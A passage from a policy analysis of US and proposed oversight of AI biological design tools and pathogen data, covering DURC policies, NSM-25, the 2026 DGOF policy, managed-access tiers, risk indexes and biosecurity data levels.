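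The committee did not propose changing the DURC system. It listed the 2024 policy among those that oversee pathogen research but "do not include AI". This description is correct for the policy's binding rules but leaves out its voluntary advice on computational models.

### Whether to withhold data

Much of the disagreement between the two studies concerns training data. Homeland Security wanted criteria for keeping some sensitive sequences away from AI developers, but the National Academies doubted that anyone could withhold sequences selectively.

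They argue that it is difficult to work out which features of the training data lead a neural network to a particular prediction. Developers therefore cannot identify in advance a few data points whose removal would prevent dangerous predictions, such as which changes make a virus more virulent, while preserving useful ones, such as whether a virus that delivers a vaccine is harmless. They would have to remove large amounts of data, which would also hinder legitimate research because a model's abilities depend on the amount of data it learns from.

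This is a good argument against removing raw genome sequences, which have many uses, but a weaker one against removing a table that measures how particular mutations affect virulence. The committee's if-then strategy depends on officials being able to recognize data of that kind. If they can recognize it well enough to monitor it, they can also consider restricting it, though they would still have to decide whether the restriction was worth the lost vaccine research.

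Restricted access is a possible compromise. The National Academies describe All of Us, an NIH program that holds volunteers' health and genetic data. Researchers can analyze the data in a secure online workspace after their institution signs an agreement and they complete training and pass an exam. They may not remove individual records or any AI model they trained there. The committee doubted that this approach would suit biological training data in general, but thought it showed how an institution could contain a whole project, from the data to the finished tool.

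Access controls can also block legitimate researchers. Vaccine researchers initially could not use AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, for work on mpox because its developers had planned to block designs involving certain viruses. The researchers got access after several weeks, a delay that could be harmful in an outbreak.

Biden's order also covered data held by the government. Section 4.7 gave the federal Chief Data Officer Council 270 days to write guidelines for security reviews. Agencies then had 180 days to review everything in their data inventories and address the most serious risks of releasing data that could help people make weapons, including by training AI on it. The reviews had to consider whether a harmless dataset could become risky when combined with other information.

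These reviews come closer to DURC review than anything else in the order, because someone would have weighed the benefits of openness against the potential for misuse before releasing scientific information. But they covered only the government's own data, and each agency would have reviewed itself. If the council had finished its guidelines on the last permitted day, July 26, 2024, the agencies would have had until January 22, 2025, to finish their reviews, but Trump revoked the order two days before that deadline.

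### The AI Safety Institute's questions

In October 2024, the AI Safety Institute published a request for information asking developers, researchers and others how they assessed the safety of chemical and biological AI models and what they did to reduce the risk of misuse. The request fits a part of the order that told the institute's parent agency to develop ways of evaluating AI for biosecurity risks, though it was not one of the tasks in section 4.4(a).

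The request used the DURC definition to explain "dual use", which gave biologists and AI developers a common vocabulary. But the institute had no equivalent of the lists of agents and effects that narrow the definition in biology. The institute was collecting opinions, and the request imposed no duties on anyone.

### Publishing standards and guidance on in silico research

Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25) on October 24, 2024. Most of it concerns the government's own use of AI for defense and intelligence. Section 3.3(g) deals with chemical and biological risks from AI, and two of its paragraphs come closer to the DURC system than the 2023 executive order did.

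In the 2024 security memorandum, Biden gave the National Science Foundation 180 days, until April 22, 2025, to "seek to convene" universities and scientific publishers. They would develop voluntary standards for publishing computational models, datasets and methods in biology and chemistry. The standards would apply to work that "could contribute to the production of knowledge, information, technologies, and products" that people could misuse to cause harm.

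The memorandum's list of knowledge, information, technologies and products comes almost word for word from the definition of DURC, but the memorandum leaves out the definition's limits. It does not require a reasonable expectation of misuse, and any level of harm is enough. A general tool for predicting protein shapes or a chemical model would easily qualify. This breadth may not matter much for voluntary standards, since publishers could decide for themselves which papers needed special treatment.

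The other paragraph gave White House offices 540 days, until April 17, 2026, to write guidance on the benefits and risks of in silico research in biology and chemistry. The guidance was to be "informed by" the 2024 DURC policy, which is the memorandum's most explicit link to the DURC system. The offices did not have to use the policy as a template, and could have met the requirement without including committees, mitigation plans or funding penalties. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) lists the guidance without mentioning the link.

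Guidance of this kind could have filled some of the gaps in section 6.2.2, for instance by defining when a model "directly" enables a dangerous design or explaining when a team should return to its committee. But neither paragraph gave universities or companies a new obligation.

The rest of section 3.3(g) is mainly about testing. Agencies were to plan classified tests of whether advanced models could help people make chemical or biological weapons, and the Energy Department was to set up a pilot project with facilities to run the tests. Several agencies were to help develop tools for screening in silico research, which could have helped a university committee with no expertise in machine learning. Agencies that released their own models trained largely on biological or chemical data were to follow the AI Safety Institute's safety guidance, where "appropriate and feasible".

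### What became of the memorandum

The memorandum remained in force after Trump revoked the order, so its deadlines still applied in 2025. NSF may have met its deadline to begin work on standards for publication. The NSF-funded National Academies workshop of April 2025 matches that task in subject and date, though a workshop could meet the requirement without producing any standards.

The guidance on in silico research was also due before officials had finished rewriting the DURC policy it was supposed to draw on. The replacement policy came three months after that deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026, updated in November) discusses the replacement and a new policy on synthesis screening but does not mention separate guidance on in silico research. It is a short overview, so it may have left out guidance that officials did write.

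Trump ended the memorandum itself on June 5, 2026, the date Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) gives for its successor. That successor, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". This wording would arguably also have withdrawn the in silico guidance, which would have been seven weeks old if officials had issued it on its due date.

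Trump's new memorandum is about getting AI into military and intelligence work faster. Its public text contains no tasks on biological research or scientific publishing, although a classified annex was due within 90 days. Unlike Biden's memorandum, Trump's is not addressed to the health department or NSF.

The table below compares the proposals and instructions that came closest to a review scheme.

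| Feature | Federal data reviews | Homeland Security's recommendations | National Academies' if-then strategy | NSM-25's publishing standards | NSM-25's in silico guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope test | Federal data that could help people make weapons or autonomous cyberattacks | AI models and data with chemical or biological risks | Biological datasets and models that pass set thresholds | Computational models, data and methods open to misuse | In silico research in biology and chemistry |
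| Trigger | A review of each agency's data inventory | Mainly the release of a model or access to data | The appearance of a dataset or capability | Presumably a plan to publish | Not specified |
| Reviewer | The agency that holds the data | Outside testers for models | Defense Department and AI Safety Institute | Not specified; universities and publishers would help write the standards | Not specified |
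| Mitigation plan | Steps to address the most serious risks | Data limits, partial release and customer checks | Not specified | To be decided in the standards | To be decided in the guidance |
| Enforcement lever | A presidential instruction to agencies | None | None | None | None specified |
| Adoption status | Withdrawn in January 2025 | Proposed only | Proposed only | Proposed only; instruction withdrawn in June 2026 | Proposed only; instruction withdrawn in June 2026 |

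The deadlines and results were as follows.

| Task | Deadline | Product | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend ways to oversee risky models (order, section 4.4(a)) | April 27, 2024 | Homeland Security report, finished in April 2024 and public in June | Delivered; not binding |
| Study how AI affects biosecurity (order, section 4.4(a)) | February 27, 2024, for the contract only | *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, March 2025 | Delivered after the order's revocation |
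| Review the security of federal data (order, section 4.7) | July 26, 2024, for guidelines; up to 180 days more for reviews | Guidelines, then a review by each agency | Order revoked on January 20, 2025 |
| Ask about the safety of chemical and biological models (AI Safety Institute) | None in section 4.4(a) | Request for information, October 2024 | Issued; consultation only |
| Start work on publishing standards (NSM-25) | April 22, 2025 | Possibly the National Academies workshop of April 2025 | Memorandum rescinded on June 5, 2026 |
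| Write guidance on in silico research (NSM-25) | April 17, 2026 | None mentioned in the Congressional Research Service's overview | Memorandum rescinded on June 5, 2026 |

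## Proposals to sort models, data and users by risk

DURC review assesses the risks of one research project at a time, so it does little about people who download the finished model years later. Several groups have proposed sorting AI models, training data or users by risk instead, and restricting only the riskiest. These proposals keep DURC's premise that a small part of biology needs extra care, but most would not have a committee decide whether a project should go ahead.

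### A list of dangerous capabilities

In 2023 Tom Inglesby and other biosecurity specialists called it premature to bring models into the DURC policy, partly because nobody had worked out which kinds of information were most dangerous. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025), which Inglesby co-wrote, addresses that gap. It takes the experimental outcomes in the 2024 US policy and works out what an AI model would have to do to bring each one about. It calls these abilities "capabilities of concern" and defines them as those that would materially help a person cause large-scale harm.

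Pannu and colleagues, for example, redefine making a pathogen more transmissible as the ability to design changes to its genome or proteins that help it spread without making it less fit. They redefine escaping detection as the ability to design a gene that works like a known dangerous one but has a different sequence, so that DNA suppliers' screening misses it. Grinbaum and Adomaitis had stretched similar outcomes to fit language models, taking "host range" to mean the cost of running one. Because Pannu and colleagues keep the biological meaning, a tester can measure something specific, such as how well the H5N1 bird flu model predicts the mutations that help the virus spread.

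Pannu and colleagues dropped the other half of the older DURC test, the list of agents. Biologists increasingly move parts of one organism into another, so the danger may not lie in any listed species. Pannu and colleagues admit that lists have the advantage of drawing a clear line. To draw one for a capability, someone has to decide how much of it is too much.

These proposals would test first for abilities that could lead to a pandemic. Tests related to toxins would come later, because toxins do not spread from person to person. This order follows the 2024 policy, which gave pandemic pathogens its strictest review. But it gives low priority to toxin design, which is one of the few dangerous things that existing tools could already do, according to the National Academies.

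Pannu and colleagues proposed that developers test a model before releasing it and compare the result with a threshold set in advance. If the model exceeded the threshold, the developer would take a matching precaution, such as retraining it without certain data, limiting who can use it or sending it to the government for a risk-benefit assessment. Pannu and colleagues left it to governments and developers to set the thresholds, and proposed no penalty.

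*Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, by Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, comments on the Trump administration's 2025 plan for AI. It recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute, identify the capabilities and datasets that could lead to a pandemic. Scientists who did not follow CAISI's access rules for those datasets could not receive federal funding or use government-funded computers. The DURC system also relies on funding conditions, so this proposal would miss the same companies, those that do not depend on government support.

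### A risk index for biological tools

In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and the research organization RAND Europe published the Global Risk Index, which rates existing AI biological tools. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the index covered 57 state-of-the-art tools and put 13 of them, or 23%, in the top "Red" band. Several of the 13 had capabilities such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Another 15 were rated "Amber", which means they should be followed up case by case.

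Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues explain in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that, under the index, a tool is more worrying if it has capabilities that could be misused, is mature enough to work well and is easily available. A detailed rubric for capability lists ways to misuse each of eight categories of tool, from those that design viral vectors (viruses that carry genes into cells) to those that automate experiments. A vaccine-design tool, for instance, might help someone find ways to keep a pathogen stable in storage.

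The published index does not disclose which tools made the final list. This avoids identifying them for attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the ratings and universities from looking up the tools their staff use. A Red rating also has no automatic consequences. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, calls for "vigilant oversight and structured monitoring" of such tools, which a one-off list cannot provide.

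RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static and is building an observatory to replace them. Software will search for new tools and make a first assessment, and experts will review the tools that look most important. The public will see summaries, while trusted government officials will get the details. A calculator will estimate a tool's risk from its characteristics and the way its developers plan to release it, then point them to voluntary safeguards. RAND stresses that the result will not be a safety certificate.

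### Managed access

A rating matters more if it determines who can use the tool. In *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024), the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, recommended a written framework for managed access and a shared platform for hosting models. The framework, Carter and Butchello's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, followed in January 2026. It drew on interviews with developers, funders and biosecurity experts, and sorted tools into four levels.

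Access depends on the risk level and on how much of the tool a person gets. Someone who downloads the model and its weights can alter it, remove its safeguards and pass it on. An API (an interface that sends requests to the developer's computers and returns the results) lets people use the model without getting a copy, and the developer can watch for unusual requests, so Carter and Butchello allow looser checks for it.

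| Level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 | A broad model of protein or genome sequences that nobody has validated in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 | A model that designs variants of a gene-therapy virus to evade immunity | The same, if they have a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
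| 4 | A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experimental data | The same, if they have a specific project that needs it | The same, if they have a reason to use it |

The H5N1 model would probably reach level 4 once the team had made some of the mutant viruses to check its predictions. The DURC system would cover the experiment, and managed access would apply to the resulting improved model.

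Developers would classify their own tools by risk. Carter and Butchello give them misuse scenarios adapted from the Global Risk Index and refer them to the Fink report's seven experiments of concern and the 2024 US guidance. A tool is rated higher risk if it was trained on new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything in nature or works across many organisms. Ideally, biosecurity experts would help, but Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many developers have no access to them. The developer makes the first assessment, as the investigator does in DURC review, but no committee has to check the developer's assessment.

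The checks on users resemble those of DNA suppliers. At level 2, an automated email check and a relevant affiliation would be enough. At level 3, the developer might hold a video call and would look for publications or other signs that the person belongs to the scientific community. At level 4, the developer would also verify the project, perhaps by reading grant documents or contacting a colleague. Even the level 4 checks are lighter than those on risky DNA orders, for which suppliers often want signed approval from a biosafety officer.

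*Know Your Scientist* (2026) makes a similar proposal but relies more on institutions. Universities already vet researchers when they hire, train and supervise them, so a model's host could accept their judgment instead of guessing users' intentions from their requests. Most designs need laboratory testing, and most people with a laboratory belong to an institution. However, institutional approval would not stop a malicious employee, and requiring it might exclude honest scientists who work independently.

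Some users may be AI agents or other bots. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, focuses on tools that contribute to biological design or experiments, especially when AI agents use them. An agent could operate software that the agent's owner does not understand. A few of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought that an API with basic identity checks would make it harder for bots to gain access.

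For general-purpose models, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio has sorted requests instead of tools. Its *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes 542 test prompts written by 15 specialists. A model should refuse 249 of them for everyone. It should refuse another 149, in a category named "Biomedical Dual Use Research of Concern", for the public but answer them for verified researchers. The benchmark measures whether a model refuses too much as well as too little, but it does not oblige companies to act on the results.

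NTI's framework is also voluntary and remains a proposal. The month after its publication, Yassif, an adviser to NTI, wrote that the organization would next define the risk tiers more clearly and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate managed access.

### Biosecurity levels for data

The National Academies expect biological tools to keep needing large datasets. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes restricting some data before developers can train on it. Its five Biosecurity Data Levels are named after laboratory biosafety levels but do not correspond to them, so data at level 3 need not come from a level 3 laboratory.

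| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below | None, or optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed access, usage logs and download limits |
| 2 | Traits such as host range and stability in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Verified identity, hardware keys and watermarks |
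| 3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and drug resistance in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use and a secure research environment |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | Advance screening and a secure environment with closer monitoring |

The secure research environments would work much like the All of Us workspace, and researchers could not export the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data. England's OpenSAFELY already handles health records in a similar way.

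Raw flu genomes would be at level 1. A table showing how thousands of mutations affect flu's ability to infect human cells would be at level 3 or 4. It is hard to say which, because the table would include some mutations that strengthen the virus and many that weaken it, and nobody knows the mix until the experiments are over.

This proposal keeps more of DURC's procedure than the others that sort by risk. The lead scientist would classify the data before collecting it, and an institutional or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. A new Pathogen Data Board, created by Congress, would write the rules and review the most worrying experiments itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body, and the rules would apply to everyone, including companies without federal grants. If Congress did not act quickly, NIH could write a first version of the rules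 for its own grantees.

Bloomfield and colleagues criticize the DURC policies for making scientists judge whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", a standard they consider too vague. Yet they define levels 1 to 4 as data "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system certain things. They see the levels as a first draft and want the board to turn them into objective rules that name virus families, types of data and quantities. Until it does, a committee would have to make the kind of judgment they criticize.

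Several of them also set out the idea in Science. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) cites the support of more than 100 researchers after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that these researchers endorsed the framework, but the longer paper says they endorsed data controls in general, with the five levels offered afterwards as a way to design them. No government has adopted the levels. Axios notes that the debate comes as the Trump administration is pushing to build AI on huge scientific datasets.

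### Whether anyone can measure a capability

All these schemes require someone to judge how dangerous a model or dataset is. Testers can assess a language model by asking it questions, but that does not work for a model that handles only genetic sequences. For Evo 2, a large model trained on genomes, the evaluators adapted an ordinary performance benchmark, which shows how well a model predicts effects that researchers have already measured. Testing whether a new design works requires making it, and making a more transmissible virus to assess a model could cause the kind of accident these schemes are meant to prevent. Pannu and colleagues discuss "peaceful proxy" tests, which would measure the ability while keeping that risk as low as possible.

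Even a good test could not separate helpful uses from harmful ones, as Moulange and Rose found with vaccine tools. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* gives the example of a model that designs antibodies against flu but could also help a virus bind more tightly to human cells.

*Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), a white paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), makes the fullest case against managed access. Rivera argues that security experts have not described the threats clearly enough for developers to know which tools to restrict, who should control them or who should have access. The paper concludes that managed access is probably the wrong measure for the tools of 2025, though more advanced ones could soon need it. The Global Risk Index, published the same month, rates 13 tools Red. Its ratings reflect what a tool could contribute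 to misuse, while Rivera wants a detailed account of how an attacker would use it.

The two sides partly agree. Rivera prefers capability thresholds to computing thresholds and recommends that CAISI define capabilities of concern. Pannu and colleagues think it would be extremely useful to learn that most models cannot do anything on their list. They disagree mostly about whether to restrict tools before these capabilities have been measured. Waiting is risky when developers plan to publish a model in full, because nobody can recall it later.

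### Whether people could rebuild restricted data

Some evidence suggests that withholding data works. Two developers left certain viruses out of their models' training data, and both models became worse at tasks involving viruses. Some of the researchers who proposed the data levels then trained one of these models, Evo 2, further on the human-virus sequences its developers had left out. It got better at predicting sequences it had not seen and which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. This confirms that the data matters, but also shows that anyone with the open model and the missing data can undo the omission.

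Much of that data is already public, and the proposed levels would cover only new data. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that evaluators should account for the capabilities a model might gain from more biological data after testing. On this view, a restriction provides time to prepare, and nobody should expect it to be permanent.

People might also get around the levels by combining individually harmless records, a risk that Biden's federal data reviews were supposed to consider. Judd (2026), in a memo for EBRC, points out that AI models can now combine records across many databases. A committee that classifies each dataset as it arrives would miss the combination. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs laboratory measurements to learn how a virus behaves, but several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. They accept that they would have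 to revise the levels if that approach keeps improving.

Their best reply is that computing power is getting easier to obtain, but measuring thousands of viral mutations takes money, skill and a suitable laboratory, so an attacker who cannot download the results would have trouble reproducing them. This seems right for now, and it is a good reason to concentrate on levels 3 and 4. It may not last, because Hopkins warns that automated laboratories could one day run thousands of such experiments to order.

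*From capability uplift to capability governance* raises a more general doubt about sorting each component separately. Connecting data, a model and an automated laboratory may create danger even if each would pass its own review. None of the four schemes fully addresses this risk, although Carter and Butchello recommend extra oversight for tools linked to laboratory robots.

### What open science would lose

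Biologists expect one another to publish their code, data and results so that others can check and improve them. Academic groups build many of the design tools, and Rivera argues that they could not afford to run managed access. Managed access would also get in the way of other scientists who want to build on a tool. Carter and Butchello's interviewees had similar complaints about fees for lawyers and cloud computing, journals that insist on open data, and the difficulty of keeping up user checks when laboratory staff come and go.

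Checks on legitimacy also tend to favor people at famous, well-funded institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. One interviewee feared that some scientists would not want to identify themselves because their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

Carter and Butchello reply that open models can still be hard to use, because running them takes expertise and expensive computers. A well-designed API can spare users both. Judd similarly argues that agencies could open federal data more widely if they had a secure way to share it. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* also treats tiered data sharing as a way to bring in more researchers. These arguments depend on someone paying for the platforms. Carter and Butchello ask funders to do so, and Rivera, despite opposing managed access for current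 tools, wants the Energy Department's national laboratories to be ready to host high-risk models.

An outbreak would be the hardest test of data controls. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a sympathetic blog post from the University of Virginia, considers what would have happened if the data levels had been in force in January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the virus on January 10, and vaccine developers were choosing their designs before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. By the published definitions, even the genome would have been at level 1. Early studies of how mutations affect the virus's binding to human cells might have counted as level 3 or 4.

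Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. The blog post's objection is that a panel would have had to make that decision before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. The levels would not have stopped the work entirely, because vetted researchers could still have used the data, but a delay of a few weeks would have mattered. An exception that took effect automatically when a new human virus appeared would address most of this objection.

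Rivera would rather use the DURC policy to give a narrow class of computational pathogen research extra review before funding and again before release. This resembles the plans for wider institutional and funder review, and it would not affect most developers. NTI also says it wants to restrict only the most powerful models. The two approaches might cover many of the same tools, but Rivera's would depend on a federal policy, while a developer can adopt managed access without waiting for one.

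### The Belfer Center's recommendations

By August 2026 some experts wanted the government to impose several of these controls together. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) recommend a new federal office to oversee biological data. The office would expand access controls based on each dataset's sensitivity, and AI developers would have to disclose more about the biological data they train on.

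Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also want federal rules for advanced AI models and automated laboratories that pass set thresholds for computing power and biological capability, whether "independently or when combined". Including combinations addresses the worry that a model that looks harmless could be dangerous when connected to a laboratory. Developers would have to test high-risk systems before release, watch for misuse afterwards and report incidents, under standards from a body such as CAISI. To offset these duties, they propose tax credits, preference in government purchasing and some protection from lawsuits for organizations that adopt strong safeguards.

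This would cover companies that take no federal grants, which the DURC system never did. But if a model had to meet both thresholds, the H5N1 model would probably not be covered, just as it would not have been under the 2023 executive order. The data office might still identify it through its training data.

Priorities differ within the Belfer Center. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from the center, mainly recommends licensed auditors for the most advanced AI models, universal screening of synthetic DNA orders longer than 50 nucleotides, and better detection of outbreaks. Its main recommendations do not include tiers for biological tools or data.

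| Feature | Pannu and colleagues | Global Risk Index | Carter and Butchello | Bloomfield and colleagues | Sherwood-Randall and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope test | Biological AI models with capabilities of concern, pandemic risks first | Leading biological AI tools, rated on capability, maturity and availability | Biological AI tools at risk levels 2 to 4 | New pathogen data at levels 1 to 4 | AI models and automated laboratories above set thresholds; sensitive biological data |
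| Trigger | A plan to release a model | Selection by the researchers | A developer's plan to share a tool, then a user's request | A plan to collect data | A plan to deploy a high-risk system; for data, its sensitivity |
| Reviewer | Developers and governments | The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe | The developer or a hosting platform | The scientist, a committee and a Pathogen Data Board | A body such as CAISI; a federal data office |
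| Mitigation plan | Data removal, limited access or government assessment | None; follow-up for Amber tools | User checks, API access and limits on sharing | Access controls and secure research environments | Testing, monitoring, incident reports and data controls |
| Enforcement lever | None | None | License terms and refusal of access | Federal law, with funders' rules in the meantime | Federal regulation, paired with incentives |
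| Adoption status | Proposed only | Proposed only as a control; published as an assessment | Proposed only | Proposed only | Proposed only |

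## The 2026 US policy and its treatment of computational research

The 2026 policy, which replaced the 2024 rules, centers DURC oversight on experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. It addresses computational research in a single three-sentence paragraph and includes none of the proposed schemes for sorting models, data or users by risk.

### Executive Order 14292

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, on May 5, 2025. The order told OSTP to revise or replace the 2024 policy. It also suspended federal funding for work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous and could seriously harm society. According to GAO, the auditing office of Congress, the order also directed OSTP to strengthen enforcement.

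Under the 2024 policy, agencies that fund research, such as NIH, still decided which experiments needed the strictest review (Reason, 2025). Some critics of that system wanted an independent body to make these decisions instead. Bills introduced in the House and Senate in March 2025 would have created an independent board to approve or refuse funding. Only Congress could set up public oversight outside the funding department, so the president's order was limited to what he could do without legislation.

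Several experts thought the order's wording was vague and broad enough to stop low-risk studies with high potential benefits, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Marc Lipsitch, who had long called for tighter oversight, cautiously supported the order. NIH's next actions suggest that the worry was reasonable. It paused 40 projects in 2025, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news report in *Science*. About half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. NIH also stopped some studies of antibodies against deadly viruses, although the scientists were not working directly with them.

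OSTP approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on July 20, 2026, according to ASPR, and the government published it on July 28. The 12-page policy replaces the 2012, 2014 and 2024 policies on dual-use research of concern (DURC), along with the 2017 guidance on pandemic pathogens. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya presented it as the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. The policy bans only federal funding for such research, and officials acknowledge in a footnote that stopping all of it would take a new law.

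### From attestation to penalty

The policy has no list of agents. Research counts as DGOF if it involves any biological agent, if it seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of seven outcomes, and if it could have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are almost the same as the seven experimental effects of concern from 2012, but creating mirror organisms (microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life) now explicitly counts as making an agent more harmful. There is also no longer an exception for defeating a vaccine for a clinical or agricultural reason. Instead, the policy directs reviewers in a footnote to weigh any benefit to medicine against the possible harm.

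The consequences of meeting the definition have changed more than the outcomes it lists have. Under the earlier policies, a dangerous experiment could go ahead with an approved mitigation plan, but federal agencies are no longer allowed to fund such experiments.

Agencies can still fund "potential DGOF research", which could result in one of the seven outcomes, if reviewers conclude that it is not DGOF. Whether research is reviewed or banned therefore depends on how likely the outcome is. The policy seems to exclude outcomes that experts consider technically possible but highly unlikely. However, it does not define "substantial risk", so scientists have no clear upper limit. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) calls the distinction between the two categories "ambiguous as written".

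Before applying for federal money, an investigator must decide whether the project fits either category and attest to the answer in writing. The university must certify that the answer is correct. If the project may fit one, the investigator and the institutional review entity (IRE) prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If an agency is considering the project for funding, they add a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan.

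A single government-wide review body then recommends whether to fund the project. It should finish within 90 days "to the extent practicable", or within 30 days for some projects that concern an emergency or national security.

The mitigation plan now has a narrower purpose, since it must change the experiment enough to ensure that no DGOF research takes place. The policy's definition adds that the plan is not for allowing "DGOF or potential DGOF research". Read literally, this wording would rule out a plan for the only research that needs one, so it is probably a drafting mistake.

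The funding agencies set up the review body, its members include government officials, and the agency that wants to fund a project makes the final decision. Bhattacharya was therefore only partly right when he wrote in The Wall Street Journal, as 虎嗅网 reports, that funding agencies would no longer be able to grade their own homework. The body does have to name its members and publish an annual report on its recommendations. This partly addresses a complaint by Lipsitch, who thought the 2024 policy gave the public too little information about the risky research under review, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024).

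DURC review has always depended on investigators to notice that their own work is dangerous. As a check, the new policy allows the review body to randomly audit up to 25% of negative attestations a year, but it does not require any audits.

An investigator and their institution can lose their current federal funding, and eligibility for new life-sciences funds for up to five years, over a false attestation or a failure to recognize and report DGOF research that arises unexpectedly. Grant terms will also make compliance "material" to the government's payment decisions. "Material" is a term from the False Claims Act, which allows the government to sue people who obtain federal money through false statements.

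An institution that takes federal life-sciences funding must evaluate all its life-sciences research under the policy, including privately funded projects. It must report any privately funded DGOF research to its main federal funder each year, but it does not have to stop that research. A company with no federal funding has no duties under the policy, but officials warn that failing to set up equivalent oversight could affect its chances of future grants and contracts. This warning gives the government a little influence over companies that the earlier policies did not reach.

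### Whether "not prohibited" means "not reviewed"

Purely computational research, which includes building models and using them to design new forms of biological agents, "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity ...". The policy does apply when a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent that resulted from computational research, if the work would count as DGOF or potential DGOF research.

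The guidance on the 2024 policy said that in silico research was outside the policy's scope. The 2026 policy contains no such exclusion and defines life-sciences research to include bioinformatics and every other discipline and method of biology. It requires an evaluation of all such research at federally funded institutions. A biology team that applies for a federal grant to train a model must therefore assess the project and attest to the result, even if the project involves no laboratory work.

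The team will usually be able to answer no, because both DGOF definitions begin with "research with a biological agent", and a model or a genome sequence in a computer file is not a biological agent.

Two other passages could support a broader reading. Investigators must consider "informational" and "epistemic" risks, and the harm to society can include "an information hazard", or harm that comes from spreading knowledge. A public model that shows people how to improve a virus could do that kind of harm. But the policy would still cover a project only if it involved an agent and one of the seven outcomes. The passages therefore matter most for laboratory experiments whose results would be dangerous to publish.

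The wording of the exemption raises more doubt. Computational work would hardly need an exemption if it could never count as research with a biological agent. The exemption is also only from prohibition, whereas potential DGOF research needs review but is not prohibited. A strict reader could conclude that a project to design a more transmissible virus on a computer still has to go to the new review body.

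This reading probably goes further than the text supports. The sentence before the exemption applies the policy to proposals to create or modify an agent, and the exemption begins with "However", which sets purely computational research apart from those proposals. The most plausible interpretation is that modelers must complete the attestation but do not need approval. The Congressional Research Service repeats the phrase "not prohibited" without addressing whether review applies, so agencies will have to settle this in their guidance.

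The 2026 policy's compulsory attestation requires more of modeling teams than any earlier DURC policy did, but it may have little effect on what they do. The new policy omits the advice in Section 6.2.2 of the 2024 policy, which encouraged institutions to consider whether a dangerous model was worth building and how to share it.

The rule on entities of concern is much stricter, and it applies whether or not the research involves biological agents. Federal agencies may not fund any life-sciences research in a country of concern, or research elsewhere abroad by an institution or person of concern. 虎嗅网 names China as one of the countries affected. A harmless project to predict protein shapes at a Chinese institute would therefore be ineligible for funding, while an American university could receive a grant for a model that designs more transmissible viruses.

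A related rule covers research in other countries whose oversight falls short of US standards. If the research could reasonably threaten public health or security, an agency must assess the risk and the institution's ability to manage it before funding the work. This rule does not mention a biological agent either. It seems to be the only part of the policy that would require officials to assess a modeling project because of what the model might do.

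Under the policy's paragraph on computational research, OSTP will convene an interagency group to "monitor advancements at the intersection of biological sciences ...". Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes the group as an oversight body that will review how people use AI in biology. However, the policy tells the group only to monitor, and gives it no power over individual projects, no deadline and no duty to publish its findings. The group's work could still influence later rules, because OSTP must review the policy at least every four years and consider the risks of new technology.

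### One model under three policies

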